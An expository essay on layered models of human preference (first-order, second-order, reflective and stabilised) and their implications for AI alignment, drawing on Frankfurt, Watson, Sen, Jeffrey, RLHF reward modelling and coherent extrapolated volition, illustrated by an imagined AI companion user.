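# Layered Models of Human Preferences: First-Order, Reflective and Stabilised Preferences in AI Alignment

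## What a preference is, and what a single ranking leaves out

A preference is an attitude that ranks one option above another, such as tea above coffee. Economists explain choices by preferences, some moral philosophers judge how well a life goes by how many of the person's preferences are satisfied, and companies that build AI systems train them on records of which answers people prefer. In all three fields, the usual model gives each person a single ranking. This leaves out the wants people have about their own wants, what they would want if they thought harder, and how some of their wants settle over months or years while others fade. These can be described as layers of preference.

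Suppose a woman talks to an AI companion, a chatbot designed for ongoing personal conversation, every night before bed. Tonight she wants to keep talking, but she also wishes she didn't want to. If she thought about it properly, with a decent idea of how the late nights affect her sleep and friendships, she would choose to talk to it only two evenings a week. A year from now she will have settled into some habit, which may be talking to it two evenings a week, every night, or never. The case is imaginary but plausible. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) lists emotional dependence on AI romantic partners among the ways AI systems help to shape what people come to want.

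### Rankings and utility functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "A prefers X to Y". They are subjective because they belong to someone. An early night may be better for her, but she does not prefer it unless she ranks it above the alternative. Preferences are comparative because they relate two options, so liking the companion only counts as a preference if she likes it more than an alternative, such as a phone call with a friend.

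Suppose she has three options tonight, and ranks talking to the companion above phoning a friend, and phoning a friend above going to sleep. Economists usually ask two things of such a ranking. It should be complete: for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. And it should be transitive: if talking is at least as good as phoning, and phoning at least as good as sleeping, then talking is at least as good as sleeping. A ranking that meets both conditions can normally be turned into numbers, by a rule *u* such that

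u(A) > u(B) exactly when she prefers A to B.

That rule is a utility function. It could assign her three options the numbers 3, 2 and 1, or 300, 7 and 0, because only the order matters. The numbers do not measure pleasure. Economists used "utility" to mean pleasure until Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that comparisons would have to suffice. So "talking has the higher utility for her" means only that she ranks talking higher, whether or not she enjoys it.

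We need more information to give meaning to the gaps between the numbers, and the standard way to get it is to ask about gambles. If she is indifferent between phoning a friend for certain and a coin toss between talking and sleeping, then the number for phoning is exactly halfway between the other two.

Real people may not fully meet the two conditions. The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap she likes. She starts with A, trades it for C, trades C for B, and trades B for A. She ends up with A again and is 30 cents poorer. Cyclic preferences can look foolish in this way without being rare. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man with an implanted device that has 1,001 settings. Each step up adds a negligible amount of pain and pays him $10,000, so each step looks worth taking,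 but he ends up at a setting where he would give back all the money to return to zero. Late-night chatting has much the same structure. Each extra five minutes takes away too little sleep to notice, but at two in the morning the user would rather have stopped at eleven.

Completeness fails too, because a person's ranking can have gaps. Some close once the person thinks or learns more, but others may never close, as in the encyclopedia's example of someone who cannot say whether she would rather lose the pyramids at Giza or the giant panda. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half of the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow.

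Even a complete and transitive ranking doesn't show how the person arrived at it. The companion is better than a phone call for comfort and convenience, but worse for keeping a friend. Philosophers call comparisons like these, each made in one respect, partial preferences, and call a person's ranking after weighing everything her total preference. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause showed in 1986 that no rule for combining partial preferences into total ones can meet four reasonable-looking conditions and still guarantee a complete and transitive result. Some researchers doubt that there is any such rule, and think that people form their total preferences on the spot when asked.

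Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, made the broader complaint in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006). He wrote that economists give a person one ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, sum up his idea of what should be done and describe what he chooses. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asked. One ordering can't do them all for the woman with the companion, because she chooses the companion every night but doesn't think she should.

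### What people choose and what they say

Nobody can observe a preference directly, so researchers infer it from what people do or say. Revealed preferences are those inferred from behaviour. In the simplest version, if a person picks X when Y was also available, researchers infer that she considers X at least as good as Y. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference entirely by choice, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, but inferring preferences from choices remains a standard tool.

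Inferring a single ranking from someone's choices can produce contradictions. A man visiting a friend chooses a cup of tea over going home. On his next visit the friend offers him tea or cocaine, and he goes home. Read as a ranking, his choices put tea above home and home above tea. He has not changed his mind about tea, but he inferred from the offer what kind of evening it might be. A more general difficulty is that, without some normative assumptions, an observer cannot work out from behaviour both what a person prefers and how rational she is. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing this. For example, a year of nightly logins is equally consistent with a strong preference that she acts on sensibly and a mild preference combined with poor self-control.

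Stated preferences are the ones people report when asked. Franklin and colleagues point out that people may not answer honestly and that the wording of the question can change the answer. Since the 1930s, psychologists have also documented a gap between what people say they prefer and what they do. Li adds that this gap does not necessarily mean that what people said was false, because circumstances can stop them from acting on what they value.

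One large advantage of asking people is that it can reveal preferences that no choice expresses, such as which lottery prize someone would like to win. She could easily say that she wishes she didn't want the companion, but the app's records would barely show this unless she acted on it, for example by deleting the app on Sunday and reinstalling it on Monday.

### Alignment and training on human ratings

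AI alignment is, roughly, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend or want. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that the term has many definitions, some of them incompatible. A common one requires a system's goals, values and behaviour to match what its creators or operators intended. Scientists mostly do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's models have, so much current research uses a narrower definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended." It matters whose intention counts, because the company behind a companion app may well intend its users to talk to it every night, which the users themselves may not want.

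Intentions are only one possible target for alignment. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) repeats the philosopher Iason Gabriel's 2020 list of targets: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Preferences have dominated in practice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls the prevailing approach "preferentist" because it assumes that preferences adequately represent human values. The paper disputes this assumption.

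The best-known way to train a language model on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to answer users' questions. Second, they show people pairs of its answers, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a separate reward model that scores answers. Third, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers now combine RLHF with other kinds of training, but it is still the main stage at which human preferences enter.

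The reward model usually rests on a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The gap between two scores therefore reflects how predictably raters choose one answer over the other, not how much they care. A 73% preference could come from a single rater who wavers, or from a group whose members are all certain, with 27% preferring the other answer.

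A reward model is also a single ranking, but with numerical scores. Lambert says that at best it reduces many dimensions to one, and that the preferences of the people it models change, sometimes within one long labelling session. He also mentions a minority of economists who think preferences are prohibitively hard to measure, partly because people have preferences over their own preferences. He notes that RLHF does not reflect that view.

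### Four ways to describe what she wants

Her wish to keep talking tonight is a first-order preference because it is about something in the world, more conversation rather than sleep. Her wish not to want this is a second-order preference, or meta-preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have or act on. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made the idea famous in 1971 with the example of an addict who does not want to want his drug. Her preference for two evenings a week is a reflective preference, one that a person holds, or would hold, after informed and careful thought. Many philosophers define a person's good by some improved version of her preferences, such as this one.

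Her habit a year from now is behaviour, so it is only evidence of a preference. If the preference behind it has settled, that preference is stabilised, meaning it persists over time and returns after small disturbances. Suppose she spends two weeks abroad without the app. The preference had settled if she resumes her usual pattern soon after she gets home, but not if two weeks away were enough to end it.

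"Stabilised preference" is a working label. No author appears to use it as a fixed term, though several use similar ones. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, a study of frail older people, uses the word only as a verb, reporting that bad experiences in hospital "stabilised preferences" for staying out of it. Consumer researchers write about stable preferences, as in Hoeffler and Ariely's *Constructing Stable Preferences* (1999). The economics paper *Preference Discovery* uses "discovered" preferences, which suggests that the taste already existed and the person only had to find it. *EpiPersona* (2026), on fitting AI systems to individual users, reserves "stable preference" for lasting aspects of someone's persona, values or identity. The working definition here is looser than either of these, since it includes a settled nightly habit that someone fell into by accident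 and that reflects little of who they are.

### Why the layers are not a ladder

A preference is second-order because of what it is about, reflective because of the scrutiny it survives, and stabilised because of how it behaves over time. It can have any combination of these properties, so they don't form a stack with the urge at the bottom, then the wish about the urge, then the considered judgement, and settled character at the top. Her case, with some invented details, illustrates all eight combinations.

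| What it is about | Survives careful thought? | Settled? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her evenings | Yes | Yes | After a year she still wants two evenings a week, and would on any amount of thought |
| Her evenings | Yes | No | She works out on Sunday that two evenings is right, and has lost interest in the plan by Thursday |
| Her evenings | No | Yes | She has wanted to talk every night for a year and would reject this if she thought about it |
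| Her evenings | No | No | After a horrible day at work she wants to talk until dawn |
| Her own wants | Yes | Yes | She has long wished that she craved the companion less, for reasons that hold up |
| Her own wants | Yes | No | A good conversation with her sister gives her the same wish, which fades in a week |
| Her own wants | No | Yes | Her family despised neediness, and she has always wished never to want company at all |
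| Her own wants | No | No | She reads a sneering article about people who talk to chatbots and wishes, for an hour, that she weren't one |

It is a mistake to assume that second-order preferences are better than first-order ones. Her wish for the two evenings a week is a first-order preference because it is about evenings rather than her own wants, even though it sounds like the most elevated thing she wants. Several of her second-order preferences are not admirable. The one that comes from the sneering article, for example, is a passing embarrassment. Franklin and colleagues guard against the same error in a footnote, saying that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strongly held first-order one.

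Writers on alignment do conflate these properties. Identity, one of the four layers that Kanwal and Tran propose, consists of commitments that persist over time and also involve higher-order preferences, so it combines duration with subject matter. They also measure reflective endorsement by the preferences a person has at the end of the period in question, though the person may not have reflected by then. After a year of nightly conversations, she might look back on them fondly without having spent ten minutes thinking about them.

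Reflection and stability may still be causally related. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites consumer research in which people who had to reflect on trade-offs later stated more stable preferences. But whether and how often reflection stabilises a preference is an empirical question, and defining either property to include the other would assume the answer.

A system that has to act faces a problem when these descriptions call for different actions. Suppose she is typing to the companion at eleven at night. It could keep the conversation going, which she wants, or try to help her want it less, which she also wants. It could hold her to the two evenings a week that she would choose on reflection, though she has never done that reflection or asked for the limit. Or it could defer to whatever preference she eventually settles into, but its replies tonight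 will help shape that preference. Kanwal and Tran observe that once preferences have layers, it is unclear which layer to treat as authoritative.

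## Preferences about one's own preferences

One possible answer is that the woman's wish not to want the companion should take priority over her craving for it, because the wish is about the craving. Since 1971, when Harry Frankfurt made wants about wants central to his account of what a person is, philosophers have argued over whether this gives the wish any authority. Frankfurt wrote about desires, which, unlike preferences, need not compare anything, but most of what he wrote also applies to preferences.

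### Frankfurt's addicts

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, starts with first-order desires, which are desires to do something or not to do it. People have many of these at once, and many never lead to action. Frankfurt defines a person's will as the desire that moves her to act, or would if she acted. If a woman wants both to talk and to sleep, and she talks, her will is the desire to talk.

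A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what the craving was like. He wants only to want the drug, not to take it, and he might even make sure he couldn't get any in case he did start to crave it.

A man may instead want his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one he acts on, not just one of the desires he has. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. It implies that he already wants to concentrate, whereas the physician may not want the drug at all.

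Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton. He counts animals and very young children as wantons, and thinks adults act wantonly some of the time. A wanton may be clever enough to plan carefully and wait for what he wants, without ever caring which of his desires he acts on.

Frankfurt then imagines three men with the same physical addiction. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. He fights the craving and loses every time. The wanton addict may have the same two first-order desires, but he does not care which one prevails. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. In Frankfurt's view, none of them has a free will, but the willing addict still takes the drug freely because he has made the craving his own.

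An unwilling, a wanton and a willing user of a companion app could all log in every night and leave the same records. Struggling might reveal that a user is unwilling, but a lack of struggle proves little. Frankfurt points out that some people are moved by kindness when they want to be kind, without forethought or effort.

### Two formal versions

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher who worked on decision theory, found a way to fit second-order preferences into an ordinary ranking. His theory ranks statements about how things might be, such as "I talk tonight". But "I prefer sleeping to talking" is also a statement about how things might be, so it can go into the same ranking. That is the idea behind Jeffrey's *Preference among Preferences* (1974). If T stands for talking and S for sleeping, the woman can hold both of these:

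T pref S

(S pref T) pref (T pref S)

The first line means that she would rather talk than sleep. The second means that she would rather be someone who preferred sleeping. They don't contradict each other, because the first compares activities and the second compares preferences.

In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a statement is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. The numbers below are invented, and all of them express how much the woman now values each of the four possible combinations.

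| | She talks | She sleeps |
|---|---|---|
| She prefers talking | 5 | 2 |
| She prefers sleeping | 0 | 8 |

She is almost certain that she prefers talking, so the top row applies tonight, where talking has a desirability of 5 and sleeping 2. Suppose she would act on either preference nine times out of ten. The desirability of preferring to talk is then 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7, and the desirability of preferring to sleep is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2. So she prefers talking but would rather prefer sleeping, and both preferences follow from a single consistent set of values.

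Amartya Sen's version, which he set out in 1974 and again in "Rational Fools", keeps the two levels apart. It begins with a set of options and then forms a second set, whose members are all the possible rankings of those options. Sen called a ranking of these rankings a meta-ranking. With three options and no ties there are six rankings to compare, but two are enough to show the idea:

R₁: talk, then phone a friend, then sleep

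R₂: phone a friend, then sleep, then talk

Suppose she places R₂ above R₁ but chooses by R₁. When all three options are available, she talks to the companion, although under R₂ she would have phoned her friend. If the app is down, she would phone her friend under either ranking, so an observer who saw only that evening couldn't tell which one she was following. R₁ describes her choices, and the meta-ranking records which ranking she would rather choose by.

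Martins explains that Sen needed meta-rankings, or rankings of rankings, because he thought people have competing motives, and a single ranking can describe their behaviour only if all the motives happen to produce the same one. Sen applied meta-rankings to morality, including the prisoners' dilemma, in which each of two people does better by cheating whatever the other does, but if both cheat, both end up worse off than if neither had. If each person ranks a more cooperative ranking above her self-interested one, and acts as if it were her own, both do better, even by their self-interested rankings.

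Jeffrey's version puts first-order and second-order preferences on a common scale, so it can represent how much of one the woman would give up for the other. Sen's version can't, because "R₂ above R₁" gives only an order, but it is a natural way to compare whole outlooks, including ones that differ in several places.

Meta-rankings are hard to observe. If the woman always chooses by R₁, her choices among the three options give no evidence of R₂, so ordinary choice data is not enough. In *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, Silva-Leander (2024) looks for versions of the revealed-preference axiom that are compatible with Sen's critique and do not assume that people consistently maximise one utility function.

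Her choices about which options to have might be evidence of how she ranks R₁ and R₂. Suppose that at six in the evening she can lock the app until morning, leaving only the phone call and sleep. Someone who cared only about getting the best option by R₁ would never do this, because the lock removes her favourite. Locking it would therefore be some evidence that she ranks R₂ higher. It isn't conclusive, because she may simply prefer an early night at six and a conversation at eleven, with no view about her own preferences at either time.

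### Duties, payoffs and second-order preferences

Someone who says "I wish I wanted that" may not be reporting a second-order preference. She may believe that she ought to want to visit a difficult uncle, and still have no wish to want it. A person can also wish to want something without believing that she ought to want it. Frankfurt says in a footnote that second-order volitions need not be moral, and that people can form them capriciously, without seriously considering what is at stake.

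Upbringing makes considered judgements harder to tell apart from attitudes absorbed in childhood. In *Free Agency* (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson describes someone brought up to think that divorce should always be avoided. Her aversion persists even though she now sees no justification for staying married. She may feel guilty and say that divorce is wicked, which sounds like a considered judgement but only reflects her upbringing. A survey asking people whether they wish they wanted something less could pick up many attitudes of this kind.

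A person may also want to have a desire because it would bring some other benefit. If someone offered the woman $10,000 to start craving olives, she would probably want to crave them. This is a second-order preference, since it is about what she wants, but it doesn't show whether she thinks olives are worth craving. Likewise, the physician would have no reason to want the craving if he could understand his patients some other way. A simple test is whether the person would still want the desire if they could get the benefit without it.

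Jeffrey's averages do not reflect this distinction. The 7.2 for preferring sleep includes the value of everything that would come with that preference, so a large enough bribe could raise it, just as a belief that evenings with friends are better could.

The same wish can rest on either kind of reason. In Charles Taylor's *Responsibility for Self* (1976), a man struggles with an addiction to overeating. He may think it degrading to be controlled by his appetites, or he may only be worried about his health. In the second case, a harmless cake would remove his reason for wanting to change. The woman's wish to crave the companion less could also rest on either kind of reason. If only tiredness bothers her, a job that starts at eleven might end the wish, but not if she thinks she is neglecting her friends.

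Watson adds that a person may also want to be rid of a desire because it is unpleasant when unsatisfied. Satisfying it would stop the discomfort, but so might a tranquilliser or a cold shower. Someone who wants relief from a craving hasn't necessarily decided that what she craves is bad.

### Whether the second order has authority

Suppose the woman really does want not to want the companion, and not for a payoff. It still isn't obvious that this wish should take priority over her desire for the companion. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, notes that a second-order desire is "higher" in the sense that it is about another desire, but Frankfurt's theory also needs it to be higher in authority, which doesn't follow from its being about another desire.

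The best-known objection is a regress. If a first-order desire needs the backing of a second-order one before it truly belongs to the person, then the second-order desire seems to need a third-order one, and so on. Watson argues that a second-order volition is itself just a desire, so adding it to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. His version of the objection doesn't depend on anyone forming fourth- or fifth-order desires. Someone could have second-order desires and not care which of them won, which would make her a wanton with respect to those desires.

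*It's Easy Being Free*, a set of notes on Frankfurt-style theories, raises a related problem. If freedom only requires the two orders of desire to match, a person can become free by changing either one. The woman could lose her craving or stop minding it. The notes find no principled reason why she should always change the first-order desire. Frankfurt would probably say that only losing the craving satisfies her present volition, but if the second-order wish is just another desire, it isn't clear why losing it should be worse.

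Frankfurt had anticipated the regress in 1971. He accepted that there was no theoretical limit to the number of orders, and thought that a person who kept forming higher-order desires would be destroying herself. But he argued that she could stop without being arbitrary. When someone commits herself decisively to a desire, he wrote, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, leaving no further question about them to ask. Watson objected that stopping is still arbitrary if being decisive only means refusing to go any higher. And if commitment does settle the matter, he argued, higher-order desires are unnecessary, because someone could commit herself directly to a course of action, such as going to bed.

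Watson's alternative is to distinguish valuing from desiring. To value something is to think it good or worth pursuing. People usually want what they value, but they can also desire things that they don't value at all. In one of his examples, a squash player who is losing badly has an urge to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The player sees no merit in the injury, not even merit that other considerations outweigh. People can also desire something they value, but out of proportion to how much they value it. The woman may think a chat with the companion is a good way to spend half an hour and still want it far more than she thinks it deserves.

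On this view the difference lies in where a want comes from, not what it is about. Hunger and a judgement about nutrition can both produce a desire to eat the same meal. Watson also thinks that practical questions are mostly first-order. People ask which course of action is most worth taking, and only rarely which of their desires they would like to act on. Once the woman concludes that two evenings a week is best, the same reasons lead her to want her preference for two evenings to prevail. Her second-order volition is then a by-product of that judgement and gets whatever authority it has from it.

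Watson has an answer to the regress as well. A person can reject some of her values only by relying on others, so if she rejected them all at once, she would have no point of view from which to judge. That gives her values as a whole a standing that no single desire has. Watson allows that these values may still conflict, and that the person may be unable to resolve some of the conflicts.

The weak point in this account is identifying what someone values. Watson suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends she would describe, when calm and not deceiving herself, as making for a good and defensible life. He admits that it is something of a fiction to suppose that most people have a well-worked-out conception of such a life. He also notes that a strong desire can colour someone's judgement while it lasts, so the woman sincerely thinks at midnight that the conversation is worth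 it, and at breakfast that it wasn't. Acting against one's values also doesn't always look like a loss of freedom. Someone may think that practising the piano would be a better use of her evening, and happily watch a bad film anyway.

Frankfurt replied in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987). According to Peeters, he conceded that his earlier talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure" but denied that a person must stop evaluating her desires at an arbitrary point. He compared it to checking a sum. Someone can always add up a column of figures again, but if her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one, it makes sense to stop. In the same way, a person can stop evaluating her desires when she finds no conflict or doubt that further thought would be likely to resolve differently. Her decision at that point makes the desire fully her own.

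This answers the question of when to stop reasonably well, but it does less to show why the result has authority. Getting the same sum three times is evidence that the answer is right, because sums have right answers. But when third-order and fourth-order desires agree with a second-order one, this may show only that the person is consistent. If she decided for good reasons, her decision has more authority, but that authority comes from the reasons, which brings Frankfurt's view much closer to Watson's.

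The reply also fits best where little conflict is left, and the woman still has a lot. Frankfurt holds that a decision need not remove the rejected desire. It turns a conflict between two desires into a conflict between one desire and the person, who has now taken sides. Peeters objects that the rejected desire still belongs to her. He imagines a student who envies a classmate's higher grade but identifies with his own wish to congratulate the classmate. The student may just want to look like a good loser, to himself as well as to others. Peeters also draws on the philosopher David Velleman's discussion of a patient of Freud's who both loved and hated his father. In Velleman's reading, the patient became ill by disowning the hatred, which is close to what Frankfurt prescribes.

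Frankfurt later appealed to "satisfaction" instead of decision, and Michael Bratman appealed to policies about how to treat one's desires. Whatever the merits of those accounts, the exchange with Watson leaves little reason to think that a preference has authority just because it is about another preference. A second-order preference may deserve priority because the person has good reasons for it or has committed herself to it, but the same can be true of a first-order preference.

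### Preferences about how preferences change

Frankfurt's theory also gives oddly little weight to where people's wants come from. In a footnote, he supposes that someone deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict. He thinks that both the addict and the person who addicted him may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He doesn't suggest that the addict's approval counts for less because someone else caused the addiction. Most people would surely care if they learned that someone had done this to them.

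Franklin and colleagues treat such concerns as a separate kind of preference, which they call a preference-change preference. It is about how one's preferences form, whereas a meta-preference is about which ones to have. Suppose the woman comes to crave the companion less, either because her sister talks it over with her or because the company secretly makes its replies duller at night. Either would give her the weaker craving she wished for, but if she objects to secret manipulation, only the first respects her preference about how her wants change. She might also read a careful, honest case for AI companions and end up wanting hers more than before, which would fit her preference about how her wants change but not her meta-preference.

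Franklin and colleagues take most of their examples of what people might object to from law and ethics. They cite the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, which prohibited AI systems from using subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in harmful ways. They also cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that hidden influence undermines autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. By this standard, manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable, but learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are fine. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom they also cite, calls an influence manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice.

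Some of this guidance is about changing behaviour, but Franklin and colleagues argue that it also applies to preferences, because behaviour and preferences affect each other. Someone who starts using an app because it is the easiest option may come to like it. In their framework, preferences also depend on what people are able to do and on the surroundings in which they choose. A company may therefore change what its users want by changing only the layout of its app.

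The article makes a reasonable case that people should prefer honest influence, but whether they do, and how much convenience they would give up for it, is an empirical question. The article presents no survey of what people want in this respect, and the rules that legislators and scholars recommend are not the same as people's own preferences.

Franklin and colleagues use meta-preferences to settle which of a person's conflicting preferences should win, and how much can be sacrificed for it. One of their examples is someone with racist instincts he wishes he didn't have. They are less interested than Frankfurt in what makes a desire truly someone's own. People resolve moral conflicts inconsistently, depending on their circumstances and on how the issue is presented, but they also seem to want their ethics to be consistent. The article describes this wish for consistency as a third-order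 preference. It can influence what someone does without being the final authority, so the regress is not much of a threat here. Even the conditions that philosophers set for idealised preferences, such as full information and no pressure, are meta-preferences in this view, and a person who trusts what she wants in emotional moments may not share them.

Their caution against letting a weak meta-preference automatically override a strong first-order one makes sense given the debate over authority, but "strong" can mean either that a preference pushes a person hard to act or that it matters a lot to them. If the push were what counted, the unwilling addict's craving would always override his second-order volition. The caution is much more plausible if it concerns how much each preference matters, and comparing that requires something like Jeffrey's common scale. In the invented numbers, talking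 tonight beats sleeping by 3 points, and preferring sleep beats preferring to talk by 2.5. These margins are close enough that neither preference should automatically override the other.

Locking the woman out of the app would serve her second-order preference poorly. If she sleeps while still preferring to talk, she gets the outcome she values at 2, when she could have had the one she values at 5. The lock would satisfy any first-order wish she has for an early night, but she would still crave the conversation. Her second-order preference is for the craving itself to change, and she may have strong views about who changes it and how.

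## Reflective preferences: what a person would want after thinking it through

If a wish gets its authority from the reasons behind it, then it makes sense to ask what the woman would want once she had gone through those reasons properly. Philosophers who define a person's good in this way usually describe a procedure that takes the person as she is, improves her in certain respects, and looks at what she wants afterwards:

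θ* = R(θ₀, C).

Here θ₀ is her present preference state (all of her preferences), C is the list of improvements, R is the process of reflection, and θ* is the resulting preference state. The usual improvements are true beliefs, a vivid sense of what each option would be like, consistent reasoning and enough time. The woman might find out how much sleep she has lost since the spring, imagine an evening with friends in as much detail as an evening with the companion, notice that she has broken the same promise to herself forty times, and take two weeks to think about it.

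### Improved selves and their advice

In Richard Brandt's version, from *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments, such as when she reaches for her phone. A desire that would survive this is rational. Brandt called the process cognitive psychotherapy. Nobody may praise or scold her during it, because he wanted facts and logic to change her desires without the influence of anyone's values. He expected it to weaken desires that rest on false beliefs or that early deprivation has exaggerated. If she craves the companion because she was a lonely child and still half expects her friends to leave, thinking about the friends who stayed might weaken the craving. If it doesn't, Brandt's test counts the craving as rational.

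Peter Railton's "Moral Realism" (1986) changed the question to what a person's improved self would want the actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

This avoids a problem with copying the improved self. If full information would cure the woman's craving, her improved self could keep the app for the odd evening without risk. But that self might well advise the real woman, who still has the craving, to delete the app.

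David Lewis added second-order desire to the procedure in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989). He roughly defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. By valuing something he meant desiring to desire it, and his ideal condition was imagining it as fully as possible. So the woman should imagine both kinds of evening in full and then ask which she would want to want. Lewis saw that the definition also depends on who "we" are, since different people might end up valuing different things. As with Frankfurt's second-order desires, what she wants to want may only reflect her upbringing. If she learned contempt for neediness from her family, she could still feel it however fully she imagined the evenings.

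In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard describes a test that people apply to themselves as they are. They step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. On her view it does so only if they can endorse acting on it as a principle, given who they take themselves to be, such as a friend, a parent or a citizen. Because people do this themselves, with whatever information they have, the result is theirs in a way that a prediction about an improved self isn't. But it is also no better than their information and their idea of themselves. For example, someone who prides herself on needing nobody could sincerely endorse a very lonely life.

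### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the most ambitious account of reflective preferences. It proposes that a superintelligent AI should work out humanity's "volition" and act on that. Yudkowsky explains the term with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because that is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

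Under this definition, the AI asks what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, which covers cases like the diamond. It also asks what they would want if they were more the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve, supposedly to protect others but really because he hates him. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his. If a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, then killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. The AI also imagines that people had "grown up farther together", because anyone who developed alone in a padded cell would turn out strange. Finally, Fred has a say in which of his desires the procedure counts.

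Yudkowsky knew that the procedure might not produce a clear answer, and named three ways it could go wrong. Spread is unpredictability, where the extrapolated person might want any of several things. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone won't want a banana if he gets one but will complain if he doesn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. At a short distance he would readily agree, at a medium distance he would need a long education first, and at a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

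The proposal is cautious about acting on distant results of extrapolation. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow. Yudkowsky thought this wouldn't justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Extrapolated wishes can more easily block something than bring it about. He was stricter still about people helping one another, and thought a friend shouldn't normally extrapolate past the point where the other person would readily agree. By that rule, the woman's sister may tell her what the late nights are doing to her, but should defer to her if she has heard the argument and still disagrees.

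"Coherent" refers to agreement between people, which depends on how strong and clear their preferences are as well as how many people hold them. A strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. The procedure is only a starting point, which the AI would use to find out what procedure people would prefer. Yudkowsky conceded that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final procedures, each of them best by its own standard, but he didn't much mind as long as the result was a good place to live. He didn't regard the details as settled either, and in the essay itself he declared part of its content obsolete two days after writing it.

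### Two arguments in two orders

So far, for simplicity, we have assumed that careful thought would lead the woman to two evenings a week. Suppose instead that she starts out undecided between two evenings and every night, and hears two arguments. The comfort argument is that an evening is worth spending in whatever way leaves her calm and cheerful, and the companion does that more reliably than her friends do. The friendship argument is that company is worth having because the other person may need her too, and the companion never will.

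If she hears the comfort argument first and accepts it, she may find the friendship argument sentimental, since being needed by people is often tiring. Accepting the friendship argument first may instead make the comfort argument seem like a case for numbing herself.

This example uses invented numbers to show the mechanism. Let *w* be the weight she gives to comfort and 1 − *w* the weight she gives to being needed, with *w* starting at 0.5. She accepts an argument only if the consideration it rests on already has at least half the weight, and accepting it moves 0.2 of the weight to that consideration. She wants the companion every night if *w* is above 0.5 and two evenings a week if it is below.

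| What she hears | After the first argument | After the second | What she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort, then friendship | 0.7 | 0.7 (she rejects it) | Every night |
| Friendship, then comfort | 0.3 | 0.3 (she rejects it) | Two evenings a week |
| Both, before judging either | 0.5 | 0.5 (the shifts cancel) | No preference |

In each row, she starts with the same preferences, hears the same arguments, and makes no factual or logical mistakes. More time wouldn't help, because in the first row she will reject the friendship argument however often she hears it, and hearing the comfort argument again would only push her further from accepting it.

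The order matters because accepting one argument changes what she finds convincing afterwards. If she only added up the shifts, every order would end at 0.5. The effects of learning plain facts often do add up more like this, and it makes no difference whether Fred learns about box A or box B first. Order has more influence on how people respond to arguments about what matters. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that even professional philosophers judged moral dilemmas differently depending on the order in which they read them, and that the order also affected which general principles they later endorsed.

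This is a serious problem for the phrase "what she would want on reflection", which implies a single answer. If it means what at least one careful course of reflection would lead her to want, she would want the companion every night and also want it only twice a week. If it means what every such course would lead her to want, there is nothing she would want on reflection about this question. To get a single answer, someone has to choose an order for her reflection, and that choice determines the answer.

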